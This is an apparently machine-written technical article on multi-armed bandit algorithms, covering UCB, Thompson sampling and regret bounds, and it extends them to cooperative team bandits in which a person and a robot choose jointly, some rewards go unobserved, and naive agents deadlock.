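# Team bandit problems in which agents choose jointly and only some see the reward

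## The bandit problem for one agent and for a team

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it does not know and can learn only by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the agent is like a gambler deciding which of several arms to pull next. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where a doctor must choose a treatment for each successive patient, and Robbins gave it its modern form in 1952. Website owners now use bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and page layouts.

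In the team version, two or more agents choose, and the payoff depends on the combination of their choices. The agents share a goal, but each controls only its own choice, and they may not see the same results. Researchers study this problem as a small, analysable model of a robot working with a person. The measure of success and most of the algorithms come from the one-agent problem.

### One agent, several arms

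*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) defines the stochastic bandit as a problem in which an agent faces K arms, each with a fixed reward distribution whose mean the agent does not know. In every round, the agent picks one arm, receives a random reward from that arm's distribution, and learns nothing about the other arms. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next arm based on its past observations.

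A bandit might have four arms that each yield either a success (reward 1) or a failure (reward 0), with success rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. An agent that knew these rates would play the first arm in every round. Without that knowledge, it must both explore, by trying arms that may turn out to be poor, and exploit, by playing the arm that has done best so far.

Regret measures how well a policy strikes this balance. It is the expected reward that the agent has lost by not playing the best arm in every round. Write μ* for the highest mean, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ for the gap between the best arm and arm i, and Nᵢ(T) for the number of times the agent has played arm i in T rounds. Then

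R(T) = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

Each pull of an inferior arm adds that arm's gap to the regret. If the agent plays the four arms 900, 60, 25 and 15 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 60 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.4 + 15 × 0.6 = 31 successes. This definition compares the agent with the arm that is best on average, not the arm that happened to give the most reward in a particular run. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this version pseudo-regret and prefer it because the other comparison adds random fluctuations of order √T, which would obscure the differences between good policies.

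The most important thing about regret is how fast it grows. Suppose an agent tries each arm once and then always plays the one with the highest average. If the 0.8 arm fails on its first pull and any other arm succeeds, the agent never returns to the 0.8 arm, because that arm's average stays at zero while the other's remains above zero. This happens in about 16 per cent of runs, and in those runs the agent loses at least 0.2 per round indefinitely. Regret that grows in proportion to T is called linear. Exploring at random at a fixed rate also makes regret linear. An agent that picks an arm at random in one round out of ten loses an average of 0.03 per round from those picks alone, however much it has learned. A good policy makes mistakes less often over time, so its regret grows only as the logarithm of T.

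### The upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling

One way to get logarithmic regret is to judge each arm by how good it could plausibly be. An upper confidence bound (UCB) index is an arm's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm. In UCB1, the version that Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed, the index of arm i after t rounds is

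(average reward of arm i) + √(2 ln t / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of times the agent has played arm i. The agent plays every arm once and after that always plays the arm with the highest index.

A small case with two arms can be worked by hand. After 100 rounds an agent has played arm A 80 times with 60 successes and arm B 20 times with 10 successes. Since 2 ln 100 is about 9.21, the indices are

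- A: 0.75 + √(9.21/80) = 0.75 + 0.34 = 1.09
- B: 0.50 + √(9.21/20) = 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18

The agent plays B, although B's record is clearly worse, because an average over 20 pulls is less certain than one over 80. If B now fails three times in a row, its average drops to 0.43 and its bonus to 0.63, and the agent goes back to A. It will eventually try B again, because ln t grows slowly but without limit, and this raises the bonus of any arm the agent isn't playing.

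The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality for averages, which implies that an arm's true mean exceeds its average plus bonus with probability at most 1/t⁴. An inferior arm can therefore have the highest index only if the best arm's average is unusually low, its own average is unusually high, or its bonus is still more than half its gap. The first two events are so rare that they add only a constant to the number of times the agent plays the arm. The third cannot happen once the agent has played the arm 8 ln T / Δ² times. Auer and colleagues use this to prove that, after any number of rounds T, the regret is at most the sum of 8 ln T / Δᵢ over the inferior arms, plus a constant. For the four arms above, this bound is about 73 ln T + 5, or roughly 680 lost successes in 10,000 rounds, while an agent choosing at random would lose 3,000.

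Thompson sampling, which dates to Thompson's 1933 work, replaces the bonus with a random draw. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. For success-or-failure rewards, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts each arm at Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and updates it to Beta(S + 1, F + 1) after S successes and F failures. In each round the agent draws one value from each arm's distribution and plays the arm with the largest draw. The draw is a guess at the arm's success rate, not a simulated reward, a distinction that *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) stresses. With the records of A and B above, a Thompson agent would have about a 2% chance of playing B next, whereas the UCB agent was certain to.

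### The logarithmic lower bound

Robbins had already found a rule that drives the average loss per round to zero. As Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, recount, nobody knew how small regret could be made until Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower bound and introduced upper confidence bounds in order to reach it. Their theorem covers every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the true means are. The condition rules out an agent that stubbornly plays one arm, which has zero regret if that arm happens to be the best and linear regret otherwise. For all the remaining policies, as T grows,

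R(T) / ln T is eventually at least Σᵢ Δᵢ / I(μᵢ, μ*),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms and I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two distributions apart. For success rates θ and λ it is

I(θ, λ) = θ ln(θ/λ) + (1 − θ) ln((1 − θ)/(1 − λ)).

The proof compares two worlds. In the first, one arm has a success rate of 0.6 and the best arm has a rate of 0.8. The second is the same except that the first arm's rate is slightly above 0.8, which makes it the best arm. A short run of results from that arm could come from either world, so an agent that drops it after too few pulls in the first world would also drop it too often in the second, where its loss would grow every round. To keep that mistake rare enough, the agent has to play the arm about ln T / I times.

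For the four arms, the three divergences from 0.8 are 0.105, 0.382 and 0.832, and the bound is 3.68 ln T. Over 10,000 rounds, that means about 88 pulls of the 0.6 arm, 24 of the 0.4 arm and 11 of the 0.2 arm, for a loss of about 34 successes. About half of this unavoidable loss comes from the second-best arm, because it is the hardest to tell from the best. The UCB1 guarantee is about twenty times larger than this lower bound. KL-UCB, a refinement that builds the divergence into the index, attains the constant in the bound, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023).

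The theorem concerns long runs and can mislead in short ones. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) finds that the bound can be arbitrarily far from UCB1's actual regret when the smallest gap, in units of the reward's standard deviation, is no larger than about √(K ln T / T). With four arms and 100 rounds, that threshold is a gap of roughly 0.2, the same as the gap between the two best arms here. The logarithmic bound is therefore a poor guide to the regret observed in a 100-round experiment with a human volunteer.

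### Two agents, one reward

A team bandit is a bandit problem in which the reward depends on the agents' joint action and all agents want to maximize the same total reward. *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (Bıyık, Lalitha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person and a robot who stack a burger together. The person places the patty and the cheese, the robot places the tomato and the lettuce, and whether the guest likes the burger depends on what both have done. The paper represents the problem as a matrix. In each round, one agent picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the joint action. Each cell has its own unknown success rate.

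The smallest interesting case has two rows and two columns. The four success rates are the ones from before:

| | Column agent plays 0 | Column agent plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays 0** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Row agent plays 1** | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The best joint action is (0,0), with the row agent's choice written first, and it succeeds at a rate of 0.8. The joint action (1,1) succeeds at a rate of 0.6, but it is a trap because neither agent can improve on it alone. If only the row agent switches to 0, the team lands on (0,1) and the rate falls to 0.4. If only the column agent switches, the team lands on (1,0) and the rate falls to 0.2. Both (1,1) and (0,0) are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. An agent can be better off playing 1 even if its partner sometimes plays 0. This holds for the row agent when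 its partner plays 1 in more than three-quarters of rounds, and for the column agent when its partner plays 1 in more than half. A team that stays at (1,1) loses an average of 0.2 successes per round compared with (0,0), so its regret grows linearly.

None of this would matter if a single controller chose both the row and the column. It would face an ordinary bandit with four arms, so everything above would apply, and it could go from (1,1) to (0,0) in one step. It would compute one index per cell and could hope for regret close to 3.68 ln T. The drawback would be the number of arms, since two agents with ten options each would give the controller a hundred cells. Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain (2021), in *Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, point out that a team whose members always have the same information is in essentially the controller's position, even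 though each member chooses only its own action.

In a decentralised team, each agent chooses its part of the joint action using only its own observations, with no messages during play. Under action asymmetry, the agents do not see each other's choices, so an agent that registers a success after playing 0 cannot tell from that round alone which of two cells produced it. Under reward asymmetry, they see different reward realisations, so they compute different averages for the same cell and may aim at different cells. Suppose (0,0) has the highest average in the row agent's records and (1,1) has the highest in the column agent's. Each plays its part of its preferred cell, so the team plays (0,1), which neither agent wanted. If their records are swapped, the team plays (1,0), the worst cell in the matrix. In the burger model, the agents see each other's past choices, but at least one of them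 sometimes misses a success, which is enough to make their records diverge.

A controller that saw everything either agent sees could imitate any decentralised pair, so decentralisation cannot make the problem easier, and a team's regret must still grow at least logarithmically. Chang and colleagues prove that agents can achieve logarithmic regret when they receive the same rewards but do not see each other's choices, and Bıyık and colleagues prove the same for a pair that sees past choices but misses some successes. Both results depend on rules designed for a team, because agents that each run a good one-agent algorithm can end up with linear regret.

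### Two other problems with almost the same name

Most papers on "multi-agent" or "multi-player" bandits study a different problem. In one large group of these papers, every agent plays its own copy of the same bandit and the agents share their findings. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) studies a problem of this type. Each of m agents picks an arm and receives a reward that depends only on its own pick. If all of them follow UCB and pool their results, each agent's regret falls to roughly 1/m of what it would be without help. The difficulty is free-riding. An agent gives up reward to explore, while everyone benefits from what it learns, so each agent would rather leave exploring to the others. The paper proposes a scheme that cuts off any agent that stops exploring or sharing.

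All agents in a team bandit want the same total, so none has a reason to free-ride. But the value of one agent's choice can depend on what the others choose, which would not happen if each agent played a separate copy of a one-agent bandit. If two agents each played a copy with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the expected totals for the four combinations would be 1.6, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8. Each agent would add 0.4 by moving to the better arm whatever its partner did, so the team could not get trapped in a worse combination.

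The other group of papers comes from a problem in radio, where two devices that transmit on the same channel block each other. In *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) study M agents who share more than M arms. An agent alone on an arm collects that arm's reward, and agents who meet on an arm all get nothing. The best outcome is for the agents to occupy the M best arms, one agent on each. The agents affect one another only through this collision rule, which they know from the start. Whenever the team falls short of the best outcome, one of the M best arms is free, and some agent can raise the total by moving there while the others stay where they are. The agents can also communicate through collisions. In Zhou and colleagues' algorithm, an agent sends a 1 by deliberately colliding on an agreed arm and a 0 by staying away.

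Agents in a team bandit also have more to learn. Two agents with ten arms have ten means to estimate in either of these problems. In a team bandit with ten options each, they have a hundred, one for each pair of choices, and no known rule relates these means to one another.

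## Describing a human-robot task as a team bandit

In Bıyık and colleagues' burger task, the person decides in each round whether the patty or the cheese goes on the bottom bun, and the robot decides whether tomato or lettuce comes next. Afterwards the person learns whether the customer was satisfied. The robot's defective sensor records half of the satisfied customers as unsatisfied.

To model a human-robot task as a team bandit, a designer has to decide what each agent can choose, how the reward depends on their combined choices, and who sees the reward. The designer must also decide whether the agents see each other's choices, who moves first, whether they can agree on rules before play, and what each knows about the other's policy. Most team bandit algorithms are proved to work under one particular set of these assumptions and may fail under another.

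### Actions and joint rewards

The person and the robot have two actions each, which makes four joint actions. A more detailed description would give the team more joint actions to learn about. If each partner had three ingredients and chose the order in which to place them, each would have six actions and the team would have 36 possible burgers. A third partner with six actions would raise the number to 216. Xu, Bi and Chang (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Player Q-Learning in Episodic Markov Decision Processes with Information Asymmetry*, point out that this growth is exponential in the number of agents and that even a central controller cannot avoid it. The description should therefore include only choices that plausibly affect the reward. Anything left out, such as how long the person grills the patty, becomes part of the random variation, and the team cannot learn to improve it.

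Suppose patty and tomato are action 0, and cheese and lettuce are action 1. The matrix from the previous section then gives a success rate of 0.8 for patty with tomato, 0.4 for patty with lettuce, 0.2 for cheese with tomato and 0.6 for cheese with lettuce. Bıyık and colleagues used these four rates in their simulations because agents easily get stuck at cheese with lettuce, (1,1). For their human participants, they drew the rates at random.

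A task needs a team model only if one agent's better choice depends on what the other chooses, as it does here. If tomato were better whether the robot's partner chose the patty or the cheese, the robot could pick it without predicting anything about its partner.

The reward could also be an amount, such as a tip, instead of a yes or a no. One very large tip could then dominate a burger's average for a long time. To prevent this, Feng, Parada and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry*, leave extreme values out of the average, using a cutoff that rises as data accumulate. They prove that regret still grows only as log T if the agents either receive the same reward or see each other's choices.

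### Rewards that need several agents at once

Some tasks have more structure than the burger matrix, where no rule connects the cells. Ledford and Regli (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Under Threshold Rewards*, study jobs such as lifting a load with several drones, where nothing happens unless enough agents pick the same arm in the same round. Each arm has a threshold, a success probability and a payoff. If at least the threshold number of agents choose the arm, it pays out with its success probability and those agents share the payoff equally. If fewer choose it, it pays nothing. The agents know none of these numbers at the start. Ledford and Regli test three agents on five arms:

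| Arm | Agents needed | Success probability | Payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best when all three agents choose arm 2. If one agent chooses arm 1 and two choose arm 3, the team's expected reward is 9 per round, and it can reach 12 only if all three switch to arm 2 at the same time. This is harder to escape than (1,1) in the burger matrix, where two agents have to switch together. But there is less to learn, because fifteen numbers describe all 125 joint actions of three agents with five arms.

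When two agents try arm 3 and get no reward, they may have been unlucky or too few, or the arm may be a decoy like arm 4, which never gives a reward. In Ledford and Regli's algorithm, T-Coop-UCB, the agents start by assuming that every arm needs the whole team. They lower an arm's estimated threshold when a smaller group succeeds, and raise it after a set number of consecutive failures. If that number is three, two agents on arm 3 will wrongly conclude that they are too few after about 22% of runs of three attempts, since 0.6³ is about 0.22. Waiting for six failures reduces this to about 5%, but the agents then take twice as long to notice when a group is too small.

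In 30 simulated runs of 10,000 rounds, T-Coop-UCB performed almost as well as a controller that knew all the numbers. This evidence is limited because Ledford and Regli prove no regret bound, and their agents exchange observations freely in every round, which a person and a robot could not easily do. The algorithm as they describe it also updates an arm's average only after a success, so the average approaches the arm's payoff rather than its payoff multiplied by its success probability. Both quantities rank these five arms in the same order, so we cannot tell from the simulations whether this matters.

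### Successes that an agent misses

The burger robot cannot detect when it has missed a satisfied customer, so it counts the miss as a failure. If a burger has success rate μ and the robot registers each success with probability p, the robot's average for that burger approaches pμ. At p = 0.5, the averages for burgers with success rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 approach 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking stays the same because every rate shrinks by the same factor, but the gaps between the rates shrink too.

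Smaller gaps between the arms' average rewards take longer to detect. When a single controller runs UCB1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 8 ln T / Δ² pulls of an inferior arm, where Δ is the gap. This limit is 200 ln T for a gap of 0.2 and 800 ln T for a gap of 0.1. A sensor that silently misses half the successes halves the gap, so it makes the limit about four times as large.

The robot needs fewer pulls if it knows when it has missed a result, for instance because its camera signals that it was off. It can then leave those rounds out of its averages, which approach the true rates. The gap between the two burgers stays at 0.2, so the robot still needs 200 ln T results to tell them apart. Only half of its pulls yield a result, so it needs 400 ln T pulls, twice as many as with a perfect sensor. In general, silent misses multiply the number of pulls by about 1/p² and known misses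 by 1/p. Bıyık and colleagues mention the version with known misses as the simpler problem and study the silent one.

Silent misses also occur in online advertising, where a missing click may mean that the user disliked the advertisement or that the network lost the signal. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) analyses a broader class of errors, in which successes and failures can be mistaken for each other. The recorded success rate is then a linear function of the true rate μ, and the paper's regret bound grows with the inverse square of the slope. For silent misses the slope is p. If a sensor mistakes a failure for a success with probability q, the recorded rate is q + (1 − q)μ and the slope is 1 − q. Bıyık and colleagues also simulated this second kind of error, and their algorithm still had sublinear regret.

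The factor of four is an approximation, because Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how close the rates are to zero or one. Gajane and colleagues' lower bound uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded rates. For true rates of 0.6 and 0.8, this divergence is 0.105 with a perfect sensor and 0.022 at p = 0.5, which makes the lower bound on the number of pulls 4.8 times as large. For true rates of 0.06 and 0.08, the factor is only 2.1, hardly more than when the misses are known. When successes are rare, almost every zero is a real failure, so knowing which few are misses helps little.

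Even when an agent knows it missed a reward, ignoring the miss can skew its choices. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, simulated clinical trials with two treatments in which patients dropped out at different rates. The algorithms ignored missing outcomes, and those that explored a lot kept assigning patients to the treatment with more of them, because it had fewer results and so looked more uncertain. Suppose two arms have the same average but one loses half of its results. A UCB agent that counts only observed results must pull that arm twice as often to keep the two exploration bonuses equal, so the arm receives about two-thirds of all pulls. A robot that often fails to see customers' reactions to one burger would likewise keep trying to make that burger. Chen and colleagues found that filling in each missing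 outcome with the treatment's current average reduced the problem.

A reward can also be partly hidden because each agent sees only its own version of it. In the reward asymmetry Chang and colleagues study, each agent receives an independent draw from the same distribution. This would happen in the burger shop if the team made two copies of every burger and each partner watched a different customer. Both agents' averages approach the true rates, so neither needs more pulls than an agent working alone, but their records differ by chance. Suppose one burger has a success rate of 0.8 and another has a rate of 0.6. After seeing 25 copies of each, an agent has roughly a 4% chance of having recorded more successes for the worse one, and the two agents rank the burgers in opposite orders about 8% of the time. *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication*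 (2023) covers a similar case, in which each agent receives its own noisy version of the reward. Noise that averages out to zero doesn't change the gaps between the average rewards, but it increases the variance, and the number of pulls grows in proportion.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) considers the extreme case, in which a robot sees which arms a person pulls but never the rewards. This corresponds to p = 0, where every arm looks equally worthless to the robot however often it is pulled. The robot can learn about the arms only from the person's choices, so what it learns depends on how the person makes them.

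### Misses that depend on the action

Silent misses preserve the ranking if the robot misses successes at the same rate for every burger, but different rates can reverse it. Suppose the robot's camera looks for smiles, and customers more often cover their mouths with a napkin when eating the burger with patty and tomato, which is juicier. The robot registers half of the successes for that burger and 90% of those for cheese with lettuce. The true success rates are 0.8 and 0.6, but the robot observes rates of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It therefore prefers the worse burger, and more data make it more confident. If it alone decided which of the two burgers to make, it would lose an average of 0.2 satisfied customers per round, so its regret would grow linearly.

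If the robot knows the two observation probabilities, it can correct the error by dividing each recorded average by its p, which gives 0.8 and 0.6 again. Gajane and colleagues build this correction into the UCB index by adding the bonus to the recorded average and then converting the sum back to the scale of true rewards. Without the probabilities, the robot cannot correct the error from its own data, because a burger with rate 0.8 whose successes register half the time produces the same record as a burger with rate 0.4 whose successes always register. A designer would have to measure the probabilities beforehand, for instance by comparing the robot's record with that of a person who sees every reaction.

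Missed rounds are less of a problem here if the robot can tell which ones it missed. If whether it misses a round also depends only on the burger, the remaining rounds still give averages of 0.8 and 0.6. The averages become biased when the misses depend on the outcome or on something related to it. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a clinical trial in which patients with severe side effects are more likely to drop out. The results from the patients who stay make the treatment look better than it is.

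Suppose half of the burger shop's customers eat in and half take their burger away. Patty with tomato satisfies 60% of those who eat in and all of those who take it away, for an overall rate of 0.8. Cheese with lettuce satisfies 70% and 50%, for an overall rate of 0.6. The robot sees every reaction in the shop but only a tenth of those outside. Among the reactions it sees, the rates are 0.64 and 0.68, so the worse burger appears better. The robot can correct this by keeping a separate average for each type of customer and weighting it by how common that type is, which recovers 0.8 and 0.6. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that UCB with this kind of correction has near-optimal regret, while any policy that ignores customer type has linear regret in some of these problems. For the correction, the robot must know the type of every customer, including those whose reactions it misses.

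### Counting regret when agents miss successes

Bıyık and colleagues measure regret in registered successes. They define the team's reward in a round as the average of what the two agents register, so a burger with success rate μ has an expected reward of μ(p₁ + p₂)/2. Suppose a team makes cheese with lettuce 1,000 times when it could have made patty with tomato, and on average satisfies 200 fewer customers as a result. If the person registers every success and the robot registers half, the team's regret is 150. If the robot registers only a fifth, the regret is 120, although the number of unsatisfied customers is the same.

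A worse sensor therefore slows learning but also reduces the regret from each mistake, so regret need not rise when observability falls, as Bıyık and colleagues note. To compare teams with different sensors, one can divide the regret by (p₁ + p₂)/2, which converts it into the number of satisfied customers lost.

No such conversion exists if the camera's miss rate depends on the burger. With the smile camera and a person who sees everything, patty with tomato is worth (0.8 + 0.40)/2 = 0.60 and cheese with lettuce (0.6 + 0.54)/2 = 0.57. If the camera caught 40% of the smiles over patty with tomato instead of half, that burger's value would drop to 0.56, and the team's official goal would be to make the burger that satisfies fewer customers. Here, the designer should define the reward as the customer's actual satisfaction, regardless of what the agents observe.

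### Visible choices, turns and agreements

In the burger task, each partner can look at the finished burger and see which cell produced the result. If the robot could not see the bottom layer, it could compare only its own two ingredients. Both would appear equally good if the person used patty and cheese equally often, with a success rate of (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 for tomato and (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 for lettuce. Yet in either row, the right choice raises the success rate by 0.4.

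Feng and colleagues give practical examples of these conditions. Radio transmitters that share a band may all see the total traffic without seeing one another's settings. Hospitals or companies that run a joint experiment know which version they have deployed, but each sees only its own results. Robots on a team without a network connection may not see one another's choices or measurements.

Bıyık and colleagues make the partners choose simultaneously, but in a real kitchen the robot could wait and see what the person puts on the bun. It would then face two ordinary two-armed bandits, one for burgers that start with a patty and one for burgers that start with cheese. Once the robot had learned to follow the patty with tomato and the cheese with lettuce, the person would be choosing between rates of 0.8 and 0.6. The trap at (1,1) would disappear, because the person could switch to the patty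 and count on the robot to adapt. But waiting takes time, and some tasks do not allow it.

Rules agreed before play suit robots better than people. Two robots can run the same program, including the same way of breaking ties, and if they receive the same data, each can work out what the other will do. The participants in the burger study learned what the task was and could see on a screen how often each burger had succeeded, but nobody gave them a rule. A robot with such a partner has to predict the person's choices or infer a policy from them. Bıyık and colleagues' robot uses the person's recent choices to predict the next one. Which agent should do the predicting depends on who sees the reward better. If nobody knows that, Bıyık and colleagues suggest assigning the roles at random.

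### What the model leaves out

In a bandit, one round has no effect on what is possible in the next, but in a kitchen, a robot that uses up the last tomato changes what the team can make afterwards. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose extending their method to Markov decision processes, in which each joint action also influences the next state. Xu and colleagues have since extended other team methods in this way, for tasks that repeat in episodes and in which every agent sees the current state. In the burger shop, an episode could be one burger and the state could be the layers placed so far. If the agents either receive the same reward or see each other's choices, regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors. If neither holds, it grows as T^(2/3), which is ten times as large for a million steps, ignoring constants. These methods require every agent to follow a protocol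 agreed in advance, so they suit teams of robots better than a robot with a human partner.

The model also gives each burger a single success rate for all customers. A rate of 0.8 might mean that every customer likes the burger four times out of five, or that most customers always like it and the rest never do. In the second case, a person who recognises the regulars could do better by matching burgers to customers than by always choosing the same one. Representing this requires a contextual bandit, in which agents receive information about the situation before they choose.

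Finally, the partners cannot talk. One sentence from the person about what to make next would solve the coordination problem in the burger task. Bıyık and colleagues exclude messages because they are often impractical or burdensome. For example, a car's lane assistance cannot question the driver after every manoeuvre. This reason is weaker in a burger shop, where the partners stand next to each other. Results from the burger model therefore apply best to tasks that are too fast for conversation or whose partners have no common language.

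### Choosing a method

The table below matches the answers to methods. The burger robot belongs in the row for silent misses, but the regret proof for that method assumes that the partner runs a particular UCB rule and plays each of its choices twice in a row, which a human partner may not do.

| What the agents see | What they need before or during play | Method | Proven regret |
|---|---|---|---|
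| All receive the same reward, but none sees the others' choices | One shared rule, including how to break ties | mUCB, by Chang and colleagues | Logarithmic |
| Each receives its own noisy reward and sees the others' choices | A shared rule | mUCB-Intervals, from *Optimal Cooperative Multiplayer Learning Bandits with Noisy Rewards and No Communication* | Logarithmic |
| Each receives its own independent reward and sees no one else's choices | A shared timetable for exploring | mDSEE, by Chang and colleagues | Slightly more than logarithmic |
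| At least one agent silently misses successes, and all see past choices | A decision about which agent predicts the other | Partner-Aware UCB, by Bıyık and colleagues | Logarithmic if both agents follow their part |
| The second mover sees the first mover's choice before choosing | No coordination or messages | The algorithms in *Decentralized Cooperative Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Information Structure* (2021) | Near-optimal |
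| The robot sees the person's choices but never a reward | A way to interpret the person's choices | The assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues | Conditions under which the robot can help |
| An arm pays only if enough agents choose it | A shared rule and free messages in every round | T-Coop-UCB, by Ledford and Regli | None |

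## Why separate single-agent algorithms fail in a team

UCB and Thompson sampling work well for one agent but can fail when each agent in a team runs its own copy. When Bıyık and colleagues simulated this on the burger matrix, regret grew linearly under both algorithms. Even if each agent follows a sound rule and has a sensible favourite, the team can keep making a burger that neither agent wants.

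### Two naive designs

Bıyık and colleagues describe two ways of giving each agent its own UCB algorithm. In naive UCB, each agent computes an index for every joint action from its own records and plays its part of the joint action with the highest index. A robot whose index is highest for cheese with lettuce places the lettuce and assumes that the person will place the cheese. In very naive UCB, each agent ignores its partner and treats its own actions as the arms. The robot keeps only two averages, one for tomato and one for lettuce, regardless of what the person puts underneath.

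Very naive UCB can fail even if both agents see every success. Suppose both try action 0 first and then action 1. After two rounds, they have the same record for each action. If they also break ties the same way, they choose the same action number in every later round, because each round adds the same result to both records. The team therefore only ever plays (0,0) and (1,1). In the burger matrix, these happen to be the two best cells. But if the designer had numbered lettuce 0 and tomato 1, the team would only make patty with lettuce and cheese with tomato, and it would lose at least 0.4 successes per round, however long it played.

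If the agents see different rewards, they can reach all four cells, but they may get stuck at (1,1). When both mostly play action 1, an agent that tries action 0 usually does so alone and gets worse results, so it goes back to action 1.

Chang and colleagues simulated a similar design, which they call agnostic UCB, with three players over 100,000 rounds. Each player treated the task as an ordinary one-agent bandit. Regret grew linearly even though all players received the same rewards.

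Naive UCB avoids these problems because it keeps a separate index for each burger. Its weakness is that an agent cannot, by itself, make the burger it chooses.

### How a deadlock forms

In the analysis by Bıyık and colleagues, the index of a joint action is

(average recorded reward) + √(c ln(1/δ) / n),

where n is the number of times the team has played it, c is a constant that controls exploration, and δ is the confidence parameter. A smaller δ means a larger bonus. If the designer knows the number of rounds T in advance, δ can stay fixed at 1/T². With T = 1,000 and c = 0.025, the value in most of their simulations, the bonus is about 0.6/√n.

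Suppose the person and the robot make each burger five times as a warm-up and then both follow naive UCB. By chance, the robot's faulty sensor has missed three of the four successes for patty with tomato but only one of the three for cheese with lettuce. Each bonus is 0.27, so the indices are:

| Burger | Successes the person recorded | Person's index | Successes the robot recorded | Robot's index |
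|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) patty, tomato | 4 of 5 | **1.07** | 1 of 5 | 0.47 |
| (0,1) patty, lettuce | 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 1 of 5 | 0.47 |
| (1,0) cheese, tomato | 1 of 5 | 0.47 | 0 of 5 | 0.27 |
| (1,1) cheese, lettuce | 3 of 5 | 0.87 | 2 of 5 | **0.67** |

The person wants patty with tomato and places the patty. The robot wants cheese with lettuce and places the lettuce. The team makes patty with lettuce, (0,1), and both agents update their records for that burger. They learn nothing new about the other three burgers, whose indices stay the same because δ is fixed.

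Another 20 burgers of this kind produce 8 successes, of which the robot registers 4. The index of (0,1) falls to 0.52 for the person and 0.32 for the robot. Their favourites still have higher indices, 1.07 and 0.67 respectively, so they make the same choices as before.

A run of successes would not help either. If the first five of these burgers had all succeeded and the robot had registered every success, its index for (0,1) would have risen to 0.79 and passed its index for (1,1). The robot would then aim for patty with lettuce instead of cheese with lettuce, but it would still place the lettuce. Likewise, the person places the patty whether the highest index is for (0,0) or (0,1). No result from the burger they keep making can change what either of them does, so the deadlock lasts forever.

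The same argument works for a matrix of any size. Suppose the row agent's favourite is in row i, the column agent's favourite is in column l, and they share neither a row nor a column. The team plays the cell (i,l), and only that cell's index changes, so the row agent's highest index stays in row i and the column agent's stays in column l. If the two favourites share a row or a column, the team plays one of them, and new data can change the choice.

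A single agent that overrates an arm soon corrects the mistake by playing it. In the deadlock, the robot overrates cheese with lettuce relative to patty with tomato, but the team never makes either. Trying each a few more times would probably settle the disagreement.

Thompson sampling cannot lock a team permanently in this way, because each agent's random draws will occasionally favour a different cell. But such draws can be rare, and Bıyık and colleagues observed linear regret for naive Thompson sampling throughout their simulations.

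### What a deadlock costs

A team stuck at (0,1) satisfies 40% of customers instead of 80%, so it loses 0.4 successes per round. Bıyık and colleagues measure registered successes instead. With p = 1 for the person and p = 0.5 for the robot, the team loses 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 of these per round. If the agents' favourites are swapped, the team is stuck at (1,0) and loses 0.6 successes per round, or 0.45 registered successes.

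Either agent could have reduced the team's loss by giving way. The team would then have lost nothing if the robot had switched to the person's favourite, and only 0.2 per round if the person had switched to the robot's. Even choosing both layers at random would have been better than the deadlock, because it satisfies half the customers on average.

Chang and Lu (2025) point out in *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* that a single agent loses little by playing either of two nearly equal options when it cannot tell which is better. But if two agents in a team each play their part of a different option, the resulting joint action may be much worse than both.

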